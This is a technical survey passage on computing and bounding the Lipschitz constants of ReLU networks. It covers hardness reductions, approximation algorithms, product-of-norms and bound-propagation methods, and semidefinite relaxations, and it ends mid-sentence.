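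The selector must also pass its choice on to the rest of the network, so each candidate gets a label in additional coordinates before the edges are computed. If the labels are b_1, b_2 and b_3, then in these coordinates g_1 equals b_2 − b_1 and g_2 equals b_3 − b_2. Starting from b_1, adding g_1 gives b_2 and then adding g_2 gives b_3, so the sum that reaches a candidate always includes its label. The labels do not affect the geometry in the first two coordinates.

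The reduction starts from a pattern graph with k vertices, each with three edges, and a larger host graph whose vertices are divided into k groups. The problem is to find a copy of the pattern in the host graph that uses one vertex from each group. Every pattern vertex gets a selector that picks a host vertex, and every pattern edge gets one that picks a host edge. These choices have to agree wherever a pattern edge meets a pattern vertex. At each such meeting, two shared coordinates contain the sum of a label from the vertex selector and a label from the edge selector. The labels are unit vectors that identify host vertices, so their sum has squared length 4 if they are equal and less otherwise. The total length therefore reaches its maximum only if all the choices agree, which means that the host graph contains a copy of the pattern.

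The pattern has k vertices and 3k/2 edges, so the selectors use 5k coordinates and the 3k meetings use 6k. One more coordinate keeps the starting points, such as (0, 5) in the example, in the sum. Each starting point is a weight vector that could be left out, so all of them have a large entry in this coordinate, and leaving one out shortens the sum too much. The network has 11k + 1 inputs. Its weights can be whole numbers, with at most nine nonzero weights per neuron.

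The four proofs start from different problems and need different numbers of inputs. Das and colleagues describe the proof by Yang Cao, Haoran Qi and Hanzhi Wang as a reduction from a constraint satisfaction problem, which then specialises to Multicolored Clique.

| Proof | Starting problem | Inputs | Norms | Exponent excluded by the ETH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana | copy of a pattern graph | 11k + 1 | ℓ2 | o(d/log d) |
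| Cao, Qi and Wang | Multicolored Clique | 2k + 1 | ℓp, rational p > 1 | o(d) |
| Das and colleagues | Multicolored Clique | 2k for ℓ2 | ℓp, rational p > 1 | o(d) |
| AI pipeline | Multicolored Clique | 2k + 1 | ℓ2 | o(d) |

The logarithm in the first row comes from the starting problem, for which the known lower bound under the ETH has the same gap. The proofs from Multicolored Clique remove the logarithm, so region enumeration is essentially optimal for convex networks as well. All of these proofs are recent, and others have had little time to check them. They all place points on or near a circle, but their constructions differ enough that a mistake in one would be unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

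### Accepting a fixed error

For convex networks with one hidden layer, a small error makes the problem much easier. With the biases set to zero, the constant L is the largest output on the unit sphere. Suppose a unit vector u makes an angle θ with the direction in which the output is largest. If z is the farthest point of the zonotope, with length L, then f(u) ≥ z·u = L cos θ. It is therefore enough to evaluate the network in finitely many directions, chosen so that every direction lies within an angle θ of one of them. If M is the largest output found, then

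M ≤ L ≤ M / cos θ.

For the six-wedge network, σ(x1) + σ(x2 − x1) + σ(−x2), twelve unit vectors spaced 30 degrees apart put every direction within 15 degrees of a sampled one. The largest output among them is 1.366, at 120 degrees for example. Dividing by cos 15° ≈ 0.966 gives an upper bound of 1.414 on the Lipschitz constant. This bound equals the true constant, √2, because the steepest direction, at 135 degrees, is halfway between two sampled directions. Sampling can certify an upper bound here because the network is convex, so its output falls no faster than the cosine of the angle from the steepest direction.

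Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that a deterministic method of this kind achieves a relative error of ε in time (1/ε)^O(d) times a polynomial. In 2018, Vladimir Shenmaier published an earlier algorithm that picks its directions at random. It works for every norm, takes time (1 + 2/ε)^d times a polynomial, and finds a sum within a factor of 1 − ε of the longest with probability at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent. Repeating it makes failure as unlikely as desired, but the resulting upper bound holds only with high probability, whereas the deterministic method proves its bound.

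The advantage of Shenmaier's algorithm over exact enumeration depends on the network's width. With ten inputs and an error of 10 per cent, the algorithm's exponential factor is 21^10, about 17 trillion. A convex network with 100 neurons has at most about 4 trillion regions, so enumeration may well be faster. With 1,000 neurons the maximum is about 5 × 10^21 regions, while Shenmaier's factor stays the same.

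Another approach is to make the network narrower first. Since σ(z) = (z + |z|)/2, a convex network with one hidden layer is a linear function plus half the sum of the terms |a_i·x|. Froese and colleagues point out that a known sampling method can replace this sum with one that has only about d log d / ε² terms and, with high probability, is accurate within a factor of 1 + ε at every input. One can then enumerate the regions of the smaller network. The written proof mistakenly adds the linear part to every remaining weight vector, but keeping it as a separate term fixes this and increases the error slightly at most. The worst-case time is longer than Shenmaier's, though Froese and colleagues suggest that the method may be faster in practice.

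All these methods still take a long time to reach high accuracy. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that no deterministic algorithm achieves every error ε in time g(d) times a polynomial in N and 1/ε, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable. In their reduction, the Lipschitz constants for the two possible answers differ by a relative amount that shrinks only polynomially with the size of the graph. An algorithm with this running time could therefore tell the two answers apart in fixed-parameter tractable time.

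Das and colleagues report that Cao, Qi and Wang give a deterministic algorithm whose running time scales with the error ε as ε^(−(d−1)/2), where d is the number of inputs, and that under the exponential time hypothesis no algorithm can reduce this dependence to (1/ε)^o(d). Each additional decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the algorithm's running time by about 10 for three inputs and about 30,000 for ten.

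These schemes require convexity. The clique reduction rules them out when output weights can have both signs, although this consequence does not appear in any of the papers. The two cases in that reduction have values 8T² and 8T² − 8, whose ratio depends only on k. An upper bound within a factor of 1 + 1/T² distinguishes them. For k = 3, it would be at most 280 × 37/36 ≈ 287.8 without a clique and at least 288 with one. An algorithm that achieved every error ε in time g(d, ε) times a polynomial in N, however fast g grows, would therefore make Multicolored Clique fixed-parameter tractable. This argument does not exclude a fixed-parameter algorithm for one particular factor, such as 2, when there is one hidden layer.

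### One input and many layers

A network with one input and h hidden layers of width n has at most about n^h regions, each an interval. The number of regions is polynomial in n when h is fixed, but can be exponential when h grows. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, a June 2026 preprint, uses these intervals to encode the assignments of a MAX-2SAT formula.

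Let T_j be the tent map composed with itself j times, with T_0(x) = x. For a formula with n variables, the network divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into 2ⁿ equal intervals and computes a signal for each variable:

b_i(x) = T_i(σ(2T_(n−i)(x) − 1)).

On every interval, b_i is either zero, which stands for "false", or a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back with slope 2^(n+1), which stands for "true". With two variables, the four intervals give the four assignments:

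| Interval | Variable 1 | Variable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | false | false |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | true | false |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | true | true |
| 3/4 to 1 | false | true |

Replacing 2T_(n−i)(x) − 1 by its negative gives the signal for "variable i is false". All the nonzero signals on an interval are the same tent, so logic reduces to simple operations. The maximum of two signals is their "or", and it is again either the tent or zero. Adding up the signals of all the conditions gives the tent multiplied by the number of satisfied conditions, and therefore

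L = 2^(n+1) × (largest number of conditions that can hold together).

Every assignment violates exactly one of the four conditions "1 or 2", "not 1 or 2", "1 or not 2" and "not 1 or not 2", so the constant for these conditions is 3 × 8 = 24 instead of 32. Håstad proved that approximating MAX-2SAT within any factor below 22/21 is NP-hard, and the equation implies the same hardness for approximating the Lipschitz constant of deep networks with one input.

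A small change to the construction strengthens the hardness result beyond the limit of less than 5 per cent. For a 3-SAT formula, the network computes the minimum of all the condition signals instead of their sum. This minimum is the tent on every interval whose assignment satisfies the formula and zero on all others. The Lipschitz constant on the inputs between 0 and 1 is then 2^(n+1) if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not, so approximating it within any finite factor is NP-hard. First passing the input through σ(x) − σ(x − 1) extends this result to the global constant.

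The June preprint mainly addresses a problem from model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints that depend on the current state of the system. The solution is a piecewise affine function of the state, and its Lipschitz constant limits how strongly the controller reacts to a measurement error. The preprint turns any ReLU network into such a quadratic program, with one variable per neuron. The constraints require each variable to be at least zero and at least the input to the neuron's ReLU. The objective penalises each variable so heavily that it takes the smallest value allowed, which is the ReLU's output. Multiplying the network's output by a large factor ensures that this output, rather than the hidden neurons, determines the Lipschitz constant of the whole solution.

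The hardness therefore carries over to quadratic programs, even when the state is a single number. But the constant can be computed in polynomial time if the number of constraints or variables is fixed. The preprint attributes the difficulty to the constraints and variables, not to the dimension of the state. This conclusion does not extend to networks of fixed depth, where the number of inputs determines the exponent of the running time.

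As a check, the preprint converts tent-map networks with up to eight hidden layers into quadratic programs and counts the regions. The counts match the predicted 2^h + 1 up to six layers. For eight layers the solver found 266 regions instead of 257, possibly because the conversion creates regions that the network does not have.

Froese and colleagues give a different proof of hardness for every approximation factor, which also shows how the running time depends on depth. Their network treats its single input as a number with k digits in base n, where each digit stands for one of the n variables of a formula. The first hidden layer determines the leading digit with step functions. The network subtracts that digit's contribution, and the next layer determines the following digit. After k layers all the digits are available, and a few more layers evaluate the formula with those k variables set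 to true. Inputs that are not whole numbers may produce digits that are not whole numbers, but the proof still holds because, if the formula has no solution, the output of the evaluation layers is never positive, whatever numbers they receive.

The depth of this network is k plus a constant, so under the ETH no algorithm takes time g(h) times N^o(h), even with one input. Depth must therefore appear in the exponent, just as the number of inputs must. These two results do not rule out an algorithm whose exponent is proportional to h + d rather than hd. Froese and colleagues rule out such an algorithm for deciding whether a network has a positive output, by distributing the k digits over about √k inputs. Each input then needs only about √k layers of decoding, so h and d are both close to √k, while the ETH still requires an exponent proportional to k. Adding one more ReLU at the output extends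 this bound to approximating the Lipschitz constant within any finite factor.

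## Bounds from layer norms and from propagating intervals

The fastest methods for bounding the Lipschitz constant always give a valid upper bound, which is all a certificate needs. They do not guarantee that the bound is within a stated factor of the true constant, and providing that guarantee is NP-hard for general networks. The bound may be twice the true constant or a million times larger, and there is no way to tell from the bound alone.

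### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The gradient of a ReLU network is the product w D_k W_k ⋯ D_1 W_1. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, measured in ℓ2. Applying several matrices in a row cannot lengthen a vector by more than the product of their norms, and the matrices D_i lengthen nothing because their entries are zeros and ones. Hence

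L(f) ≤ ‖w‖ ‖W_k‖ ⋯ ‖W_1‖.

The same argument works for other norms if we measure the matrices accordingly.

Scaman and Virmaux trace the product-of-norms bound to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Scaman and Virmaux's algorithm, AutoLip, extends it to any function that automatic differentiation can handle. AutoLip goes through the computation once, and at each operation it multiplies the bound for each input by the largest value of the corresponding partial derivative and adds the results. On a standard ReLU network this gives the product of norms.

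For the triangle network, the rows of W_1 are (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). The matrix W_1ᵀW_1 has eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3, so ‖W_1‖ = √3. The output weights (1, 1, 1) also have length √3. The product of the two norms is therefore 3, more than twice the true constant of √2.

The output weights respond most strongly when the hidden values are all equal. But the three numbers entering the ReLUs always sum to zero, so W_1's outputs have no component in the direction (1, 1, 1). Without the ReLUs, the network's output would be zero everywhere. The ReLUs set negative numbers to zero, which makes the output positive but still well below the bound from the two norms.

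The same kind of mismatch occurs in most networks. Every matrix has an input direction that it stretches most and an output direction to which it maps that input. These are its first right and left singular vectors, and the stretch factor is its largest singular value, which is its spectral norm. The product of norms is exact only if each activation layer, which acts as a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, turns the output direction of one matrix into the input direction of the next, and such a matrix can seldom do this.

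### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux designed a second algorithm, SeqLip, to recover part of this loss. It splits each middle weight matrix into two factors, using the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, and gives each factor the square root of Σ. With two hidden layers, the gradient w D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 then falls into two parts,

w D_2 U Σ^(1/2) and Σ^(1/2) Vᵀ D_1 W_1,

each containing a single activation layer. SeqLip finds the largest norm of each part over all patterns of its layer and multiplies the results. The answer is still an upper bound, and it never exceeds the product of norms.

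To estimate how much SeqLip can gain, Scaman and Virmaux consider an idealised network in which one singular value of each matrix is much larger than the others. If u is the output direction of one matrix and v is the input direction of the next, the activation layer between them contributes the factor |Σ u_i v_i|, summed over the active neurons. This factor is largest when the active neurons are exactly those with u_i v_i > 0 or exactly those with u_i v_i < 0.

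Now suppose that u and v are independent random directions in n dimensions. For large n, their entries behave like independent standard normal variables divided by √n. A standard normal variable has a mean absolute value of √(2/π), so |u_i v_i| has a mean of 2/(πn). Half of the total comes from the positive products, and adding up n terms gives

n · ½ · 2/(πn) = 1/π.

Each activation layer therefore reduces the constant by a factor of π, and the product of norms does not include this reduction. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the product is too high by a factor of at least π⁴ ≈ 97.

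This is the most favourable case for SeqLip, and the advantage shrinks quickly as the other singular values grow. Scaman and Virmaux prove a general inequality under which the guaranteed gain per activation layer falls from 3.14 to about 1.85 if the second singular value of every matrix is a tenth of the first. If it is half of the first, the inequality does not guarantee any gain. In trained networks, the singular vectors of neighbouring layers may also be correlated.

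Their experiments with trained networks show a smaller gain. The networks had two inputs and 20 neurons per hidden layer, so a grid search could come close to the true constant.

| Hidden layers | Grid search | SeqLip | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.56 | 21.47 | 33.04 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 72.87 | 134.4 |
| 6 | 6.51 | 130.2 | 294.6 |
| 9 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

With nine hidden layers, SeqLip improves on the product by a factor of about 8, whereas the idealised calculation would give π⁹, or about 30,000. SeqLip's result is still about 144 times the grid-search value.

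### When SeqLip stops being a certificate

With one hidden layer there is nothing to split, so SeqLip computes the formal constant itself. On the triangle network it returns exactly √2. But computing this constant for graph networks in general means solving MAX-CUT, so maximising over patterns is NP-hard even for a single layer. Scaman and Virmaux try all patterns for layers of up to 20 neurons, up to about a million per layer. The singular value decomposition and the final multiplication take polynomial time.

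For wider layers, Greedy SeqLip uses gradient ascent on the slopes, which can stop at a pattern that does not give the largest norm. Take the graph network of a square in which each of the four edges joins a corner in {1, 3} to a corner in {2, 4}, so that its constant is √4 = 2. If the search reaches the pattern with neurons 1 and 2 active, only two edges are cut and the norm is √2. Any small change of slope within the limits of 0 and 1 lowers the norm, so the search stops there. Reporting √2 as an upper bound would make the certified radius about 41 per cent too large.

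For very large layers, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. This can lower the result further, because discarding parts of a matrix never raises its norm. On AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Greedy SeqLip gives 5.45 million, compared with 36.2 million for the product of norms. The smaller number may well be above the true constant, but this is unproven. In the small networks of the table, the greedy version stayed within 0.01 per cent of exact SeqLip, which is evidence that the search works well there but does not certify the results for larger layers. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also describes these approximated bounds as not guaranteed.

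Scaman and Virmaux compute the norms of convolutional layers with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW and then returns ‖Wv‖ for a vector v of length 1. This number approaches ‖W‖ from below, so a strict certificate based on the product of norms has to add a bound on the remaining error.

### Two inexpensive improvements

The product of norms also depends on how the weights are scaled. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and multiplying its outgoing weights by λ leaves the function unchanged, because σ(λz) = λσ(z). Doing this to one neuron of the triangle network with λ = 10 raises the product from 3 to about 17.5. Kuang and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the product arbitrarily large, so the product has no finite approximation factor even for networks with one hidden layer.

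The same freedom can tighten the bound. Kuang and colleagues searched for the scales that minimise the product on a network of width 100 trained on MNIST, which lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method called ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, so rescaling achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. Rescaling cannot tighten the bound for the triangle network, because its three neurons play identical roles and equal scales are already the best choice.

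What does help there is to separate the average slope of each ReLU from the rest. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, use this idea for smooth activation functions, and their inequality for one hidden layer also holds for ReLUs. Since σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the network is half a linear function plus half a sum of absolute values. The norm of the linear part can be computed exactly, and only the other part needs the product of norms:

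L(f) ≤ ½‖w W_1‖ + ½‖w‖ ‖W_1‖.

This never exceeds the product. For the triangle network, w W_1 is zero, so the bound is 1.5, only 6 per cent above √2.

The inequality becomes stronger if we know more about the slopes. Suppose the inputs come from a small region where the slope of neuron i stays between α_i and β_i. We put the midpoint of this range into the linear part, which leaves a remainder whose slope has magnitude at most (β_i − α_i)/2. If every neuron is either always on or always off in the region, all the remainders vanish and the bound equals the norm of the one gradient that occurs there.

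### Following a box through the network

Interval propagation is a way of finding such slope ranges for a box of inputs. It has three steps.

1. Going forwards, compute an interval that contains every number that can enter each ReLU.
2. Mark a neuron as always on if its interval is positive, always off if it is negative, and undecided otherwise. The slope is then 1, 0, or unknown between 0 and 1.
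3. Going backwards from the output, multiply the weights and slopes, keeping an interval for each entry of the gradient. Use the largest absolute value in each interval to bound the norm.

An example with two hidden layers is

f(x, y) = σ(σ(y)) − σ(σ(y) − σ(x)),

which equals the smaller of σ(x) and σ(y). Its gradient is (1, 0), (0, 1) or zero, so its constant for ℓ∞ changes is 1.

In a box of radius 1/2 around the input (1, 3), x lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and y between 2.5 and 3.5, so both neurons of the first layer are on. The difference σ(y) − σ(x) lies between 1 and 3, so both neurons of the second layer are on too. The backward step gives (1, 0), and the bound is exactly 1.

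The bound is exact whenever no neuron is undecided, because the backward step is then an ordinary gradient computation.

With radius 2, x lies between −1 and 3 and y between 1 and 5. The neuron σ(x) is now undecided, and so is the second-layer neuron that receives σ(y) − σ(x), since its input ranges from −2 to 5. Let s be the slope of this second-layer neuron. The derivative of the output is s with respect to σ(x) and 1 − s with respect to σ(y), so each entry of the gradient gets the interval from 0 to 1, and the bound on the ℓ1 norm is 2. The two entries cannot both be 1, because a larger s raises one and lowers the other, but keeping a separate interval for each entry discards this connection.

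| Radius of the box | Undecided neurons | Entry by entry | Bounding the sum | True local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The fourth column uses the fact that at radius 2 neither entry can be negative. Their absolute values then add up to at most s + (1 − s) = 1, so bounding the sum directly gives the exact constant. This fails at radius 4 because the sign of the second entry is unknown.

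Once every neuron is undecided, the result depends only on the weights, so it cannot fall below the formal constant, which is 2 here. The product of the layer norms, for changes measured in ℓ∞, is 4.

Interval propagation also loses information in the forward pass. If x lies between −1 and 1, σ(x + 2) lies between 1 and 3, and σ(x + 3) between 2 and 4. Subtracting the intervals puts σ(x + 3) − σ(x + 2) between −1 and 3, although the difference is always 1. Interval propagation would therefore mark a neuron that receives this difference as undecided, even though the neuron is always on.

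Linear bound propagation avoids this particular error by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the previous layer instead of constants. For example, a ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and 1 stays below the line (z + 1)/2 and above the line z/2. Substituting such bounds layer by layer bounds the network's output by a linear function of its input, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute. In the example above, x cancels and the difference comes out as 1.

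### From Fast-Lip to RecurJac

Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lip in 2018, in the paper that also proved that the smallest adversarial perturbation is hard to approximate. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* explains that Fast-Lip bounds the input to each neuron and then bounds each coordinate of the gradient, layer by layer. According to *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018), these gradient bounds quickly weaken as depth increases.

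RecurJac makes better use of signs. If the derivative of the output with respect to an undecided neuron's value is known to be positive, a particular gradient entry is largest when the neuron's slope is 1 for a positive incoming weight and 0 for a negative one. RecurJac fixes the slope accordingly, merges the neuron's layer into the next weight matrix, and bounds the resulting shallower network in the same way. It uses intervals only when the sign is unknown. For ℓ∞ changes, it also bounds the sum of all gradient entries with known signs, as in the fourth column of the table.

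The recursion multiplies the running time of Fast-Lip by at most the number of layers. On a network with nine hidden layers of up to 2,048 neurons, trained on the small colour photographs in CIFAR, computing one local Lipschitz constant on one processor core took 2.4 seconds with Fast-Lip (printed as "FastLin") and 10.5 seconds with RecurJac. Two variants that build up the gradient from the input side sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds, but they took 1 hour and 5 hours because they handle thousands of columns instead of one row for each of the few output classes.

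Zhang and colleagues also found a way to get stronger certificates from local constants. A move of length R from a fixed input passes through smaller balls first, where the bound is lower. The output therefore changes by at most the integral of the local bound over all radii from 0 to R, instead of R times the bound for the largest ball. In the example with the minimum, the entry-by-entry bound is 1 for radii below 1 and 2 for radii from 1 to 2. For a move of length 2, integrating bounds the change by 3, whereas multiplying bounds it by 4.

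RecurJac used this integral on adversarially trained MNIST networks and certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.116 with two hidden layers, against 0.096 for Fast-Lip. These radii cover changes towards the class with the second-highest score. With three hidden layers, the radii were 0.074 and 0.042, so RecurJac's advantage grew from 20 to 74 per cent.

### Linear bounds on the gradient

Shi and colleagues apply linear bound propagation to the backward step as well. If a neuron is undecided and the derivative J arriving from the later layers lies between −1.5 and 1.5, multiplying J by an unknown slope between 0 and 1 gives at most max(J, 0). RecurJac bounds this by the constant 1.5, whereas Shi and colleagues use the line J/2 + 0.75, which rises from 0 at J = −1.5 to 1.5 at J = 1.5. They prove that no other straight-line upper bound is closer to max(J, 0) at any point in between. Because this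 bound depends on J, terms can still cancel in an earlier layer.

On a network with 16 inputs and hidden layers of 64 neurons, they tested how the bounds change with the size of the box. The values are Lipschitz constants for ℓ∞ changes to the input.

| Radius | Exact solver | Shi and colleagues | RecurJac | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 33.02 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.00 | 16.17 | 33.02 |
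| 0.1 | unfinished | 17.45 | 20.25 | 33.02 |
| 0.2 | unfinished | 40.34 | 65.28 | 33.02 |

At the smallest radius, all the local methods match the exact value. At radius 0.2, both polynomial-time local bounds are larger than the product of norms, even though the product does not depend on the box. Zhang and colleagues had found RecurJac's bound to be orders of magnitude smaller than the product even for very large boxes, so which bound is smaller depends on the network. Since a local bound and the product are both valid, one can compute both and keep the smaller.

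The product took about 0.01 seconds, the method of Shi and colleagues 4 to 6 seconds, and RecurJac 17 to 19 seconds. The exact solver took 8 seconds at radius 0.01 and 404 seconds at 0.05, and did not finish within 1,000 seconds at the two larger radii. Splitting undecided neurons into separate cases can tighten the linear bounds but takes more time.

A tighter line at each neuron does not guarantee a tighter final bound. On the shallowest network that Shi and colleagues tested, RecurJac gave 15.45 and their own method gave 16.00, where the true value was 15.42. But on the deepest network of the same width, their method gave 36 and RecurJac gave 195, which was looser than the product of the layer norms, 181.

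For image classifiers, the linear bounds are much lower than the product of norms but still high. The values below are averages over 100 test images, without splitting. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time for the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
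| CIFAR-10, deeper convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, deeper convolutional | 87 million | 714,000 | 25,100 | 137 s |

On the CIFAR-10 network, each score may move by up to 1.05 million times the change per input coordinate, so a lead of 10 between two scores would certify the prediction only against changes of about 5 millionths per coordinate. No exact values are available for these networks, so it is unclear how much of that factor comes from loose bounds and how much from steep functions.

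Shi and colleagues say that their method does not scale to networks with tens of convolutional layers, and that it suits ℓ∞ better than ℓ2 because it bounds each coordinate separately. Later work has extended the approach to other activation functions and norms. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds the derivative of the activation function by linear functions. It applies these bounds to barrier functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system stays within a safe set of states.

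For ℓ2, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combines slope ranges with semidefinite bounds. Its algorithm processes the network one layer at a time, using the earlier layers to limit how far each neuron's input can move within a ball. If that input changes by at most L per unit of distance and the ball has radius δ, it stays within Lδ of its value at the centre. This narrows the neuron's slope range before the algorithm moves on to the next layer. On small enough balls, the bounds come close to the norm of the gradient at the centre, as expected when few neurons are undecided. Xu and Sivaranjani report that the amount of computation grows linearly with depth. Each layer requires solving a small semidefinite problem or, in the fastest version, evaluating a closed formula.

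## Semidefinite bounds and the factors they guarantee

For networks with one hidden layer, a semidefinite relaxation gives a bound for ℓ2 changes that is at most about 25 per cent above the formal constant. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap unless P = NP. The product of norms and interval propagation do not limit how far their bounds can exceed the constant. The semidefinite relaxation also loses its 25 per cent guarantee when the network has more hidden layers.

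### From signs to unit vectors

With one hidden layer, the formal constant F is the greatest length of a sum of some of the vectors a_1, …, a_n, where a_i is the weight vector of neuron i multiplied by its output weight. Each neuron has a switch s_i that is 0 or 1. If we write s_i = (1 + t_i)/2 with t_i = 1 or −1, and let a_0 be the sum of all the a_i, the chosen sum becomes

½(a_0 + t_1 a_1 + … + t_n a_n).

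Reversing every sign in the bracket leaves the length unchanged, so a_0 can have a sign t_0 of its own. Squaring the length gives

F² = max ¼ Σ (a_i·a_j) t_i t_j,

where the sum runs over all pairs i, j from 0 to n and the maximum over all choices of signs. The relaxation replaces each sign t_i with a unit vector v_i in n + 1 dimensions:

S² = max ¼ Σ (a_i·a_j)(v_i·v_j).

Signs are the special case where all the vectors lie on one line, so S is a certified upper bound on F.

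The new problem is easier because its objective is a linear function of the inner products v_i·v_j. The matrices of inner products of unit vectors are exactly the positive semidefinite matrices (symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues) with ones on the diagonal. These matrices form a convex set, so every local maximum of the objective is global. Standard solvers find the maximum to any desired precision in polynomial time.

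In the triangle network, the three weight vectors have squared length 2, their inner products are −1, and their sum a_0 is zero. The objective is therefore

¼(6 − 2(v_1·v_2 + v_1·v_3 + v_2·v_3)).

Two of the three signs must agree, so their pairwise products sum to at least −1 and the maximum is 2. If unit vectors replace the signs, they can point 120 degrees apart, so every inner product is −1/2 and the maximum rises to 9/4. The relaxation therefore gives S = 1.5, while the true constant is √2, about 1.41.

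A solver that stops early may return a number below S, which need not be an upper bound on F. To avoid this, we can look for numbers y_0, …, y_n such that the diagonal matrix of the y_i, minus the matrix with entries ¼ a_i·a_j, has no negative eigenvalue. Then for any signs t_i, ¼ Σ (a_i·a_j) t_i t_j is at most Σ y_i t_i² = Σ y_i, so the sum of the y_i is a valid bound on F², however the solver found them. For the triangle, y_i = 3/4 for each neuron works, because the largest eigenvalue of the second matrix is 3/4. The sum is 9/4, which proves that no choice of vectors does better than the 120-degree one.

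This check matters most for fast solvers. *(DNN)^2* (2026), which applies semidefinite relaxations to other questions about neural networks, speeds up the computation by restricting the vectors to very few coordinates. This makes the problem nonconvex, so a local optimum gives a valid bound only if a separate proof shows that it is global.

The semidefinite bound is at most the split bound ½‖w W_1‖ + ½‖w‖ ‖W_1‖ of the previous section, and hence at most the product of norms. By the triangle inequality, the term with a_0 contributes at most ½‖a_0‖ = ½‖w W_1‖ to S, and the remaining terms at most ½‖w‖ ‖W_1‖ for any unit vectors v_i. On the triangle network, the semidefinite and split bounds are both 1.5.

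### Rounding the vectors back to signs

To find out how much larger S can be than F, we turn the optimal vectors back into signs. Draw a random direction g and set t_i to 1 if v_i·g is positive and to −1 otherwise. Two vectors at an angle θ get different signs with probability θ/π, so the average of t_i t_j is 1 − 2θ/π, which equals

(2/π) arcsin(v_i·v_j).

The average value of the original objective is therefore (2/π) · ¼ Σ (a_i·a_j) arcsin(v_i·v_j). The power series arcsin(x) = x + x³/6 + 3x⁵/40 + … has only positive coefficients. Its first term contributes exactly (2/π)S². The later terms cannot lower the total, because for every power k the sum Σ (a_i·a_j)(v_i·v_j)^k is the squared length of a vector, namely the sum of the tensor products of a_i with k copies of v_i. On average the signs therefore achieve at least (2/π)S², and some choice of signs does at least as well as the average.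 Hence

F ≤ S ≤ √(π/2) F,

and √(π/2) is about 1.253. Yurii Nesterov proved the factor π/2 for the squared problem in 1998, and Wang and colleagues applied it to the formal constant.

Rounding also produces an activation pattern, which gives a lower bound on F. In the triangle, a random direction separates one of the three vectors from the other two with probability 1, so rounding finds a pattern with norm √2 ≈ 1.414. Together, the two bounds place F between 1.414 and 1.5.

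For the graph networks built from MAX-CUT, the relaxation is the one Michel Goemans and David Williamson introduced in 1995. They showed that rounding achieves at least 0.878 times the relaxed value, so S exceeds the Lipschitz constant of these networks by at most 7 per cent.

In a convex network with one hidden layer, F is the true constant, so the guarantee applies to it. In other networks, the guarantee may not be useful for estimating the true constant. For example, on the staircase with n ramps, the relaxation returns exactly n, although the true constant is 1.

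### Grothendieck's inequality and the ℓ∞ norm

When we measure input changes in the ℓ∞ norm, F is the largest ℓ1 norm of a subset sum. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is the largest value of its inner product with a vector of signs, so a second set of signs enters, with one sign r_j for each input coordinate. If A_ji is the j-th coordinate of a_i, then

F = max ½ Σ A_ji r_j t_i.

The relaxation again replaces all the signs with unit vectors. For the triangle network it gives 3√3/2, about 2.60, where the true constant is 2.

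The power series argument fails here because the coefficients A_ji are arbitrary numbers, not inner products. Nevertheless, Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s that the relaxed maximum is at most K_G times the maximum over signs, where K_G is a constant that does not depend on the size of the matrix. Nobody knows the exact value of K_G. *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (Briët, Regev and Saket, 2014) gives about 1.676 as the best known lower bound, and Wang and colleagues give 1.783 as an upper bound.

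The upper bound comes from a rounding method that Jean-Louis Krivine published in 1979. Let u_j and v_i be the optimal vectors for r_j and t_i, and let c = ln(1 + √2), about 0.881. Krivine's method first replaces the vectors with new unit vectors whose inner products are sin(c u_j·v_i). Rounding these produces signs whose average product is

(2/π) arcsin(sin(c u_j·v_i)) = (2c/π) u_j·v_i.

Every term shrinks by the same factor of about 0.561, whatever the sign of its coefficient, so K_G is at most 1/0.561 ≈ 1.782. The new vectors consist of tensor powers of the old ones, weighted using the coefficients of the sine series. These coefficients alternate in sign, and the construction puts all the minus signs into the vectors that replace the v_i. Each new vector then has squared length sinh(c), where c is the number that makes this length 1.

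### Why a better factor is out of reach

A network of the form

f(x) = |v_1·x| + … + |v_n·x|

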